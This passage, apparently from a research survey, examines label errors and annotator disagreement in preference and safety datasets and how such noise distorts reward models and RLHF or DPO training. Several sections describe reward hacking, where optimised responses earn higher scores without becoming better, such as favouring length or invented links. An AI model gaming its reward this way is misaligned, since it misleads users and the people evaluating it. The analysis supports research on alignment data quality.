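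Many of the errors come from the rules that generated the labels. One chosen response about business etiquette in Japan includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. An older automatic judge probably preferred it for its length. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, 21% of items were suspect. A program had marked responses correct if they met a formal requirement, such as a word limit, even if another response served the user better.

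The highest rate, 32%, was in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, which pairs a short, accurate response with a detailed one that contains a deliberate factual error. Land and Bikel argue that the extra detail can outweigh the error. But this section is meant to test whether a model ranks accuracy above style. By that standard, the labels may well be right, and the strong models that reject them may be biased toward long answers.

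Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference tests, while other reward models agreed with about 38%. In a test where 10% of the labels are wrong, that difference alone raises the model's score by four points. The model may have seen the test items during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Its training data is not public, so Land and Bikel could not tell which.

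Developers also test reward models on held-out parts of training datasets, including the HH-RLHF test set in which Song and colleagues confirmed 191 errors.

### Safety tests scored by a judge model

Many safety tests use a judge model instead of an answer key. The judge labels each new response as safe or unsafe, or as a refusal or an answer. Its errors can depend on the tested model's writing style, which makes them especially likely to distort comparisons between models.

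In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. A small language model, Gemma-3-4B, helped decide which responses were refusals. Three people then reread 500 responses labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27.2%) contained an answer. Typically, the tested model had said it lacked data or personal opinions, then given a number anyway. The three reviewers agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss's kappa = 0.976).

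The researchers then wrote a rule-based screen to extend the check to all 218,901 responses labelled as refusals. It flagged 79,818 of them (36.5%) as probably not refusals. In the reviewers' sample of 500, it flagged 138 (27.6%), and the reviewers agreed that 123 of those were not refusals. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates, so the sample was probably not typical of the whole collection. The reviewers also checked only responses labelled as refusals, so their review doesn't show how many real refusals the judge missed.

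The study's main measure was the difference between the refusal rates for sensitive and harmless questions. After correction, the average difference across the 26 models fell only from +7.3 points to +6.2, because mislabelled refusals had inflated both rates. It fell much further for some models, from +20.5 to +1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model that often gives long, hedged responses, and from +27.3 to +11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The average for the other 24 models rose slightly. Ranking the models by this difference using the original labels would have placed FANAR far too high.

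An imperfect judge can still detect large differences between models. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge a safety method called SafeMoE. GPT-4o rated 17.4% of the original model's responses as safe, compared with 90.8% for the largest SafeMoE version. Human annotators supported the overall result, and a judge would have to be wrong extremely often to create a 73-point gap. A smaller SafeMoE version scored 90.1%, and that 0.7-point difference could easily come from judge errors. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, the related model GPT-4o-mini disagreed with two human annotators on 7% of responses.

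## When annotators disagree, is anyone wrong?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, and 60 choose A. A dataset that uses majority vote records A as better and treats the other 40 answers as mistakes. But several situations would produce the same count, and asking the same people again would help to tell them apart:

| What lies behind the 60–40 split | Share who repeat their answer |
|---|---|
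| Everyone leans slightly towards A and wavers | 52% |
| 20 people prefer A, and 80 have no view and pick at random | 60% |
| 60 people prefer A, and 40 prefer B | 100% |
| Everyone prefers A, but 40 misread the question | 100% |

Only a clearer explanation of the task would separate the last two cases. Separating the cases matters because each needs a different remedy. More annotators will average out wavering, and better guidelines will fix a misread question. If people's values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts. If annotators have no view on the question, their answers aren't worth collecting.

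### Errors, careless and shared

Some disagreement is plainly error rather than a difference in point of view. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety dataset for which 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The annotators answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 annotators for faults such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

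The majority label from the remaining 104 annotators differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. Random errors would nearly cancel out among so many people, so most of that gap must come from something the annotators shared, not from careless work. In 30% of conversations the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts came from the team that writes the guidelines, so the majority may often have been wrong under those guidelines.

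### Working out an annotator's rules

Asking annotators to explain their labels is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead inferred each annotator's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model, and built one for each DICES annotator in four steps:

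1. They drew up a list of features that might matter for safety, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject".
2. A language model marked which features each conversation contained.
3. An algorithm looked for a short set of rules that reproduced one annotator's labels. A rule might say that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. If no rule applies, the conversation counts as safe.
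4. The researchers compared these rules with a set fitted to the expert labels. A rule that only the annotator had showed where that person was stricter.

The first tests of the method used language models. When one copy of GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted rules revealed the difference. For five ordinary LLM annotators, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels held out from fitting.

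In DICES, some annotators had rules that applied whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues call this a misreading, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. But the form may have contributed. The screen highlighted the last reply as the part to assess, while the questions, as Aroyo and colleagues describe them, were about whether the conversation contains harmful content or bias. Someone who took those questions literally would have labelled the whole exchange.

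Other disagreements came from gaps in the guidelines. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject without objecting. The expert called this safe, but some annotators thought the chatbot was letting the remark pass. Others objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guidelines settled neither case, so it is hard to call either side wrong.

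Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers do not claim that age caused the difference, and two groups chosen at random would also disagree about some borderline conversations.

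All these examples involve annotators who were stricter than someone else, because the rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe. They do little to explain why the DICES majority, when it disagreed with the experts, was far more often too lenient than too strict. The analysis also included all 123 annotators, so some of the inferred rules may describe careless work by the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

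Language models disagree about safety too. On the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, each pair of the five LLM annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of responses. If each response had one correct label, this would imply that each model was wrong on about 5% to 11%. BeaverTails came without detailed guidelines for the models to follow, so part of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of "unsafe". Oesterling and colleagues infer that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This estimate is loose because it applies results from five older or small models, on one category of harm, to human annotators.

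Better guidelines can't always avoid a dispute about values. For example, Anthropic's constitution has included a principle about encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who spells out what brotherhood requires must also choose whose idea of it to use.

### Differences in taste and values

For preference pairs, much of the disagreement is about style. The researchers behind *Diverging Preferences* read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had taken opposite sides, and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause:

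| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and neither length is wrong. Even the last row includes more than annotators' errors, because two people can notice the same mistake in a response and disagree about how much it matters. The percentages are approximate. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, they often chose different reasons for the annotators' disagreement, with a kappa just under 0.6.

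Annotators' personal traits do little to predict their safety judgments, though their disagreements may still reflect deeper values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts.

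Models adapted to a particular person also predicted that person's ratings better than general models did. This suggests that people differ in lasting ways that demographics don't capture. But some of the improvement may come only from learning how a person uses the scale, such as a tendency to give ratings in the top half.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Personalising a model makes sense only if the person has a stable view. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reported the consistency tests on PRISM and PluriHarms described earlier, argues that many annotators have none. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered out of politeness.

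Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. They illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM in which one person rated exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart:

| Kind of response | Example | Ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no view at all | "Hello", answered with a normal greeting | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
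| Measurement artifact: a product of confusion or inattention | The chatbot repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | The chatbot agrees with a political opinion | 63, 85 | 1 |

The researchers looked only at ratings that had changed, so stable preferences, the most useful kind, could not appear, and the counts don't show how common each kind is. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers called a response a non-attitude when they could see no plausible reason to care about the exchange, so the greetings ended up in that category.

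PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. About 17% of these ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. This looks like a preference that depends on wording, but the annotator may not have known enough about reactors to see that both requests were dangerous, in which case the 0 is an ordinary error.

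#### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. In their appendix, they describe repeatedly drawing panels of five from all the annotators, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure apparently adds the two counts together, but filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

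The paper does not report how many labels would flip after removing the same number of annotators at random. Some certainly would. If 100 people split 52 to 48 on a prompt, dropping 50 of them at random reverses the majority about a quarter of the time, and panels of five are even less stable. Close splits are probably common because most PluriHarms prompts are borderline.

Chance is a much less likely explanation for another of their findings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. (Filtering would raise the overall average by about half that, because the consistent annotators already make up half the group.)

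In this analysis, however, an "inconsistent" annotator is one whose ratings vary a lot within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they vary in general. By this measure, someone who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking looks inconsistent, while someone who gives both 95 looks consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who make careful distinctions and keep those who call everything on a topic harmful, which would help explain why the "consistent" half was stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering this way would improve a reward model.

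### The same responses in two formats

If annotators have settled preferences, the format of the question should make little difference to their answers. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a COMEDI workshop paper, tested this on 720 items from HH-RLHF. Thirty-three graduate students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students labelled each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" vague.

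Agreement between students was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. A student's own ratings and direct choice gave the same result, including ties, in 60% of cases and opposite winners in 12%.

The formats produced strong disagreement on different items. The two lists of disputed items had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical lists. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. The evidence is fairly weak, because a large gap between two students is partly a matter of luck. Repeating the same format might have changed the list almost as much, but Dsouza and Kovatchev ran each format only once. Two unrelated lists would have overlapped by about 0.1, so some items seem harder than others in both formats.

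They also compared these lists with items on which pairs of small language models disagreed. The models' labels were based on the probability each model assigned to each response. The models mostly agreed closely, with kappas above 0.8, but the items on which they disagreed hardly overlapped with those on which the students disagreed (less than 0.07). Projects that send an item to people only when several models disagree about it may therefore miss items that divide people, although today's much larger models may be better at finding them.

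The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and direct comparisons conflicted in about 60% of cases. But for human annotators, the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of comparisons, close to the students' 12%. In the other conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

### What majority vote hides

A majority vote can remove random errors, but it also removes any sign that people disagreed. A soft label preserves the split by recording the share of annotators who chose each response, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the reward model's loss becomes

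loss = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The two kinds of label reward very different scores:

| Score gap d | Implied share choosing A | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.25 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which matches the annotators' split. The loss from the majority label keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model to be more certain than the annotators were.

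Soft labels alone may not solve the problem, because a single score can't distinguish a response that everyone finds average from one that half the annotators love and the other half hate. *Diverging Preferences* trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label, which has much the same effect as a soft label. It then tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could distinguish pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed. Both kinds of model did slightly worse than chance.

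A distributional reward model gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ, which measures how much people differ about it. If the scores of A and B vary independently, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If A's average is half a point higher and both spreads are 0.2, about 96% of people should prefer A. With spreads of 1.4, the same half-point lead gives 60%.

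The researchers' 2024 version of this model predicted individual choices about as well as an ordinary reward model. Given one pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, it identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each grade from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Both versions did better than chance, but they are too unreliable to replace asking several people.

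A distribution of labels doesn't show who disagrees. If 100 annotators split 60–40 on every item, the same 40 people might be outvoted each time and never determine a label. Or the minority might change from item to item, so that everyone is in the majority about 60% of the time. Models of individual annotators can distinguish these cases. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules that marked as unsafe some conversations the overall majority had called safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. Because their rules can only mark conversations as unsafe, this would let stricter groups override the majority but give more lenient groups no extra influence.

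### The model still has to act

A natural objection is that a deployed model must either answer a request or decline it, so someone must eventually settle the disagreement, and a majority vote does so with little effort.

RLHF will largely settle the disagreement in the majority's favour, even if the reward model represents the split perfectly. Suppose a reward model has learned the correct reward gap of 0.41 between responses A and B, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. By the formula behind DPO, the best trained model favours A over B by a factor of e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, although only a narrow majority of annotators preferred it.

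A model has to either answer or refuse, but the dataset can still record how annotators split. Suppose 40% of annotators call an answer unsafe, and the developer considers giving an unsafe answer five times as bad as refusing a safe request. The expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for answering and 0.6 for refusing, so the model should refuse. A majority label of "safe" would lead it to answer. This calculation treats the share of annotators who call the answer unsafe as the probability that it is unsafe, which is reasonable when they are judging a matter of fact. If they disagree about values, the developer has to choose between those values, and recording the split at least makes that choice visible.

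Other disagreements don't need one answer for everyone. A model can adjust the length of its answers to the user, or ask what an ambiguous prompt means. Current ways of scoring models may penalise this flexibility. In *Diverging Preferences*, an LLM judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant response every time. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost five times. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks, so that models don't lose points for choices on which people disagree.

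## What do wrong preference labels do to reward models and trained models?

Random label errors mostly shrink the gap between the scores a reward model gives to better and worse responses. Errors that follow a pattern can make it score the worse response higher, and a language model trained on those scores will produce more of whatever the annotators overrated.

### How random flips shrink the scores

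Suppose response A deserves a score Δ points higher than response B. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula choose A with probability σ(Δ). If a random slip then reverses each label with probability ε, A ends up as the chosen response with probability

P(A chosen) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)

The first term covers labels for A that were recorded correctly, and the second covers labels for B that were recorded as A by mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with a separate ε for each pair.

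With ε = 0.2 and a true gap of 3, the probability is 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.772. The standard loss makes no allowance for slips, so a reward model with plenty of data settles on the gap that would produce 77.2% without any. That gap is ln(0.772/0.228), or about 1.2. Other gaps shrink by different amounts:

| True gap | Labels for A before flips | Labels for A after 20% flips | Fitted gap |
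|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 |

Even if every annotator means to choose A, 20% of the labels will favour B, so the fitted gap for a pair can never exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. But as long as the error rate ε is below 50%, a larger true gap still gives a larger fitted gap, and the responses keep their order.

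This treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives every response a single score, so the gaps between scores have to add up. If A is three points above B, and B is three points above C, the labels imply a gap of 1.22 for each of those pairs but only 1.38 between A and C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise puts neighbouring responses about 0.9 apart. A is then about 1.8 points above C, which is more than the limit for a single pair, but the order is still right.

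Flipped labels also make the preference order harder to learn from a limited number of labels. A flip rate of ε multiplies the majority's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so a reward model needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect that lead. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

### Why a pattern in the errors matters more

A dataset can have a low average flip rate even when most labels in one group of pairs are wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Suppose that in another dataset, 15% of pairs compare an honest response with one that contains an invented link. Annotators choose the response with the invented link in 70% of these pairs and label all other pairs correctly. Then 10.5% of all labels are wrong, which is lower than most estimates for HH-RLHF. But a reward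 model fitted to these labels scores the response with the invented link 0.85 points higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct it.

A pattern in label errors can make a reward model rank a worse answer above a better one, even if no group of pairs has mostly wrong labels. Take the annotators described earlier, who choose correctly 95% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model can reproduce both rates by giving 1.67 points for being better and 1.27 for being longer. It then ranks all of these pairs correctly. But in a new pair where the quality gap is half as large, the better answer gets only 0.84 points for quality, so a longer, worse answer scores 0.43 points higher.

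A preference for length does show up in real reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary reward model on 40,000 preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench. The model was right on 76.4% of the easy pairs but only 33.6% of the hard ones, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. On the hard pairs, its scores correlated with length at 0.49.

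Label errors may not be the main reason reward models favour longer answers. Longer answers are often better, so a reward model can also learn to favour them from correct labels. Some of RM-Bench's hard pairs may also be mislabelled, which would make a reward model look worse than it is.

### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

The label-flipping experiments by Shen and colleagues show how much random error a reward model can take. With 30% of the labels flipped, reward models built on four different language models kept these shares of their peak accuracy:

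| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets fairly robust to label flipping, but the percentages of peak accuracy retained understate the damage, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of 55%, and the model has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% means an accuracy of 66.5%, a much smaller loss.

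When Shen and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF, the chat version of Llama 2 degraded far less than the plain version. Meta had used part of that dataset to train the chat model, so the model may have already learned from the original labels.

The models became less confident without reversing their preferences, as the formula predicts. With ε at 0.3, the formula caps every probability at 70%. Because the models had been overconfident, this change also reduced the average difference between their confidence and their accuracy on UltraFeedback from 0.183 to 0.086.

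We can learn little about label noise by comparing datasets, because they also differ in subject. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best results on RewardBench's safety questions at every training size, and training on 10,000 of its pairs worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Adding more pairs often did not improve RewardBench scores.

#### Corrupted grades in HelpSteer2

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted the HelpSteer2 preference labels, which run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to 3 (much better). They replaced a share of the labels with a number drawn at random from the seven grades, then trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model with a loss designed for graded preferences. A random draw reverses a preference in only three cases out of seven. In three others it keeps the same winner, and in one it produces a tie. The second column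 shows the share of clear preferences that this would reverse, and the others show accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
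| 100% | 43% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

Accuracy on safety barely changed until more than half the labels were random, while accuracy on hard chat questions fell with each increase in random labels. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal. That fits the formula, since the order of two responses is easier to recover when the true gap between them is large.

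The reasoning scores are harder to explain. They fell to 61.9%, rose to 72.4%, and were still 66.8% when the labels contained no information. The table appears to show one training run per row, so differences of several points may be chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also write that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, where the averages were 65.5% and 65.4%, but on RewardBench the average fell by four points.

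A second experiment moved labels up or down one grade with equal probability, which the researchers call "systematic shift" noise. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly above the score for the original data. This shows that imprecise grades do little harm. The researchers conclude that the model absorbs systematic biases, but the errors had no overall direction, so the experiment doesn't test annotators who all lean the same way. A one-grade move also can't reverse a preference, because the scale has a tie between preferring one response and preferring the other.

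### Labels that a reward model contradicts

Real annotators' errors are harder to study because nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues used the score gaps from their ten reward models to sort HH-RLHF into groups, then trained new reward models on individual groups. A model trained on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and one trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance.

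Reversed labels would produce the first result, but so would the way Wang and colleagues chose the pairs. They selected pairs whose responses the ten models had ranked opposite to the labels, so a new model trained only on those pairs was bound to learn the opposite of the preferences in the rest of the dataset. Its accuracy could have fallen below 50% even if the labels reflected honest minority opinions.

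*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted HH-RLHF pairs by their loss during training. Reward models trained on the half with the lowest loss learned faster and predicted test preferences better than those trained on the half with the highest loss or the half whose loss varied most. Low-loss pairs are also the easy ones, so the result does not show whether wrong labels or difficult comparisons explain the difference.

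Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The project had trained the first on three other datasets and the second on the same three plus HH-RLHF, so the difference between them shows roughly what HH-RLHF added. The share of HH-RLHF labels that the models matched rose from 57% to 74%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". They then had GPT-4 Turbo assess the helpfulness and harmlessness of every response, and compared its preferences with the human labels:

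| The models and the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sides with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both models match it | 48% | 86% |
| Only the second model matches it | 26% | 74% |
| Neither model matches it | 18% | 34% |
| Only the first model matches it | 8% | 47% |

When neither model matched the label, GPT-4 Turbo's choice usually differed from it too. Many of these labels are probably wrong. If so, the term "resistance" is misleading, because the reward model was right not to learn them. In the last group, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the annotators' about half the time. Some of those labels must be close calls, but others are probably correct, and the second model got them wrong after training on them even though the first had matched them.

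The second model still learned the intended preference for harmless text. Other things being equal, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text, while the first model scored it 0.85 points lower. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points in the first model to 0.81 in the second. But the second model remained sensitive to tone. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses to sound more positive, its scores were more likely to contradict the human labels.

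### How training magnifies an overrated response

A trained model favors responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates one kind of response by b points, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds of that kind against the others by e^(b/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. DPO is based on the same formula.

Suppose 0.1% of a starting model's answers contain invented links, and these answers are otherwise as good as the rest. Someone checking a few hundred of the starting model's answers would probably find none with invented links. If β is 0.2 and the reward model overrates the answers with invented links by one point, their odds rise 148-fold and they make up 13% of the trained model's answers. If it overrates them by two points, they make up 96%.

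Random flips that only shrink the gaps have the opposite effect. With a true gap of 3 and β = 1, the trained model should favour A over B by 20 to 1, but the fitted gap of 1.22 reduces that to 3.4 to 1. Lowering β to 0.4 brings the ratio back to about 21 to 1, but no single β corrects every pair, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

In a dataset of realistic size, random flips also leave random errors in individual scores, and optimisation favours responses that these errors overrate. Best-of-N sampling, a simple form of optimisation, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose all the responses are equally good, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The response it keeps will be overrated by an average of 1.8 points when N is 16 and 2.5 points when N is 100.

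Duan and colleagues ran a best-of-N test with an ordinary reward model. As selection became stronger, they saw reward hacking, in which responses earn higher scores without becoming better. They attribute this to noisy labels combined with shortcuts such as length, but the test doesn't show how much each contributes. They used a second, "gold" reward model to measure response quality, so the test would not have revealed any bias that the two models share.

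Wang and colleagues found that noisy reward models also made the reinforcement learning step less stable.

### Varying the errors and testing the final model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, followed label errors all the way to the trained model. To control the error rate exactly, they replaced human annotators with a reward model of 11 billion parameters and defined its verdicts as correct. They corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

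- Each label flipped with the same fixed probability.
- A label followed the Bradley-Terry formula with added randomness, so close pairs flipped more often.
- Each response's score received a random error before the comparison.

They then used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts or continue a dialogue. Its win rate was how often the gold reward model preferred its response over the starting model's.

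Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still beat the starting model at a noise rate of 45%, but lost to it at 50%, where the labels carried no information. The amount of data needed to recover the correct order rises steeply near 50%, which would explain most of this curve. Xu and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that flipping ten percentage points more of the labels can lower the win rate by 30 points. That is accurate only for noise rates above 40%, and most estimates of real error rates are well below that.

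The three kinds of error did about equal harm, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the error rate rather than the type of error. But none of the three favours any particular kind of response. The gold reward model was also trained on human preference data, so if annotators overrated long answers, it probably does too, and labels with that bias would count as correct in the experiment.

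Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested errors with a direction. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with DPO, flipping labels either at random or according to the length of the responses, so that the data came to favour shorter ones. This table gives reward accuracy, or how often the trained model ranked the chosen response higher on test pairs:

| Flips added to the training data | Reward accuracy |
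|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% |
| 10%, by length | 51.7% |

A quarter as many flips did almost twice as much damage. The effect may be unusually strong in HH-RLHF, where the two responses in a pair are often so alike that length is one of their few consistent differences. The experiment's test labels also did not share the bias, an advantage that real audits lack. If annotators prefer long answers in both the training and the test data, a model that learns this preference gains accuracy on the test.

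Cho and colleagues also measured the quality of a model's answers. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not compare the model with its starting point. They then tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate was 32.1% with the original labels and 25.1% with 20% flipped. Three further runs on the original labels averaged 31.4% with a spread of 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

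### When training still works in theory

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that training with DPO and similar losses can tolerate flip rates close to 50% under certain conditions. Their setting is much simpler than a real preference dataset:

1. Every answer is a single token, and only two answers exist, such as "yes" and "no".
2. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere. Prompts whose correct answer is "yes" cluster around one direction, and those whose correct answer is "no" cluster around another.
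3. Each label flips independently with probability ε.
4. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.
5. The preference pairs stay fixed throughout.

Let N be the number of pairs, d the number of dimensions of the sphere, and γ a measure of how tightly the points cluster. If the two directions are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

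then, with high probability, the trained model misranks no more than a share

c · e^(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ)))

of new pairs, where C and c are constants. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If γ is 1, the exponent is about −273, and the model makes practically no mistakes. For much looser clusters, with γ = 1/8, it is only about −6.

The result depends on flips cancelling out, since a correct label moves the boundary between the clusters in the right direction and a flipped one moves it the other way. With N labels and a flip rate of ε, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by about (1 − 2ε)N, while random variation in that difference grows only as fast as √N. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 therefore lets the flip rate come about seven times closer to 50%. If the clusters are loose, the number of pairs has to grow at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. As ε approaches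 50%, the error rate rises almost linearly to 50%.

Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no statements about a model's own behaviour, written for Anthropic's evaluations. On statements about a willingness to make acausal trades, the model's representations of the two classes were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy stayed high even when a large share of the labels were flipped. On statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy declined at much lower flip rates. The effect of label noise also depended partly on the model. An instruction-tuned version separated the classes more widely and stayed accurate best as labels were flipped, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B did worst.

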